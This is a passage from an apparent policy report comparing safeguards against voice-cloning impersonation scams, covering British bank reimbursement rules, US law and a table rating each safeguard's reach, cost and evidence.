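British rules also give banks a financial reason to stop scam payments. Since October 2024, banks have had to repay most people whom a scammer tricks into making a domestic bank transfer, with a limit of £85,000 per claim when the rule began. The sending bank and the bank that holds the scammer's account split the cost, so both lose money when a scam succeeds. Repayment doesn't take money from the scammer. Losses to police and bank impersonation scams were already falling before the rule, so the later fall doesn't show that it worked.

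US federal law protects customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but it generally doesn't help someone whom a caller persuaded to send the money. American banks therefore have less to lose from letting such a payment through.

### The safeguards side by side

In the table, M marks an entry based on a measurement and J marks a judgement about how the safeguard works. Even the measured entries in the last column are mostly about something other than money lost.

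| Safeguard | Scams it touches | Works against open-weight tools | Cost to honest users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message that AI can speak local dialects | Synthetic local voices posing as people (J) | Yes (J) | More doubt about real local callers (M) | Fewer "human" answers in two experiments; payments untested (M) |
| Training | Calls like those in the training (J) | Yes (J) | Time, and some doubt about genuine offers (M) | Weak on phone calls, with signs of fading in two weeks; better on screens (M) |
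| Spam labels | Calls from suspect numbers (J) | Yes (J) | Missed calls when the label is wrong (J) | Fewer answers to mock calls by 27 people (M) |
| Warnings based on the caller's words | Familiar scripts in any voice (J) | Yes (J) | Privacy (J) and false alarms (M) | More suspicion among 98 people; payments untested (M) |
| Caller ID authentication | Faked numbers (J) | Yes (J) | Little (J) | About 55% of calls signed in one US data set (M); effect on losses unknown |
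| Family code word | Callers posing as relatives (J) | Yes (J) | A conversation, and a word to remember (J) | No measured effect (J) |
| Calling back on a known number | Nearly all impersonation (J) | Yes (J) | A few minutes (J) | No measured effect (J) |
| Payment holds | Any scam paid by bank transfer (J) | Yes (J) | Delays to genuine payments (J) | Indirect, from falling British losses (J) |
| Consent checks | Clones made through a provider (J) | No (J) | Wrong refusals, and barriers for people who can't speak (J) | Four of six services easy to get round in 2025 (M); effect on losses unknown |
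| Watermarks | Speech from tools that add a mark (J) | Rarely, since users can often skip the mark (J) | Suspicion of lawful AI callers (J) | Mixed results in tests of noise and compression (M); effect on losses unknown |
| Accent restrictions | Synthetic voices in the withheld accent (J) | No (J) | Fewer usable voices for people with that accent (J) | No measured effect (J) |

Scammers can choose tools that lack provider safeguards, so the somewhat better laboratory evidence for those safeguards is a poor reason to prefer them to code words or call-backs. The argument for calling back is based on how phone networks route calls, so the only open question is whether people will do it.

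Under the invented assumptions in the earlier example, refusing to write impersonation scripts saved £830,000 of £92.4 million in British impersonation losses. New payment checks would save as much if they cut those losses by 0.9% after allowing for scammers who switch to other methods. Banks' existing checks had failed to prevent these losses, so the remaining victims may be unusually hard to stop from paying, but the required cut is small.

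Payment holds do nothing when a victim buys gift cards or hands cash to a courier. A warning based on the caller's words or a filter on the provider's side could still catch those calls, since the scammer has to ask for the money somehow.
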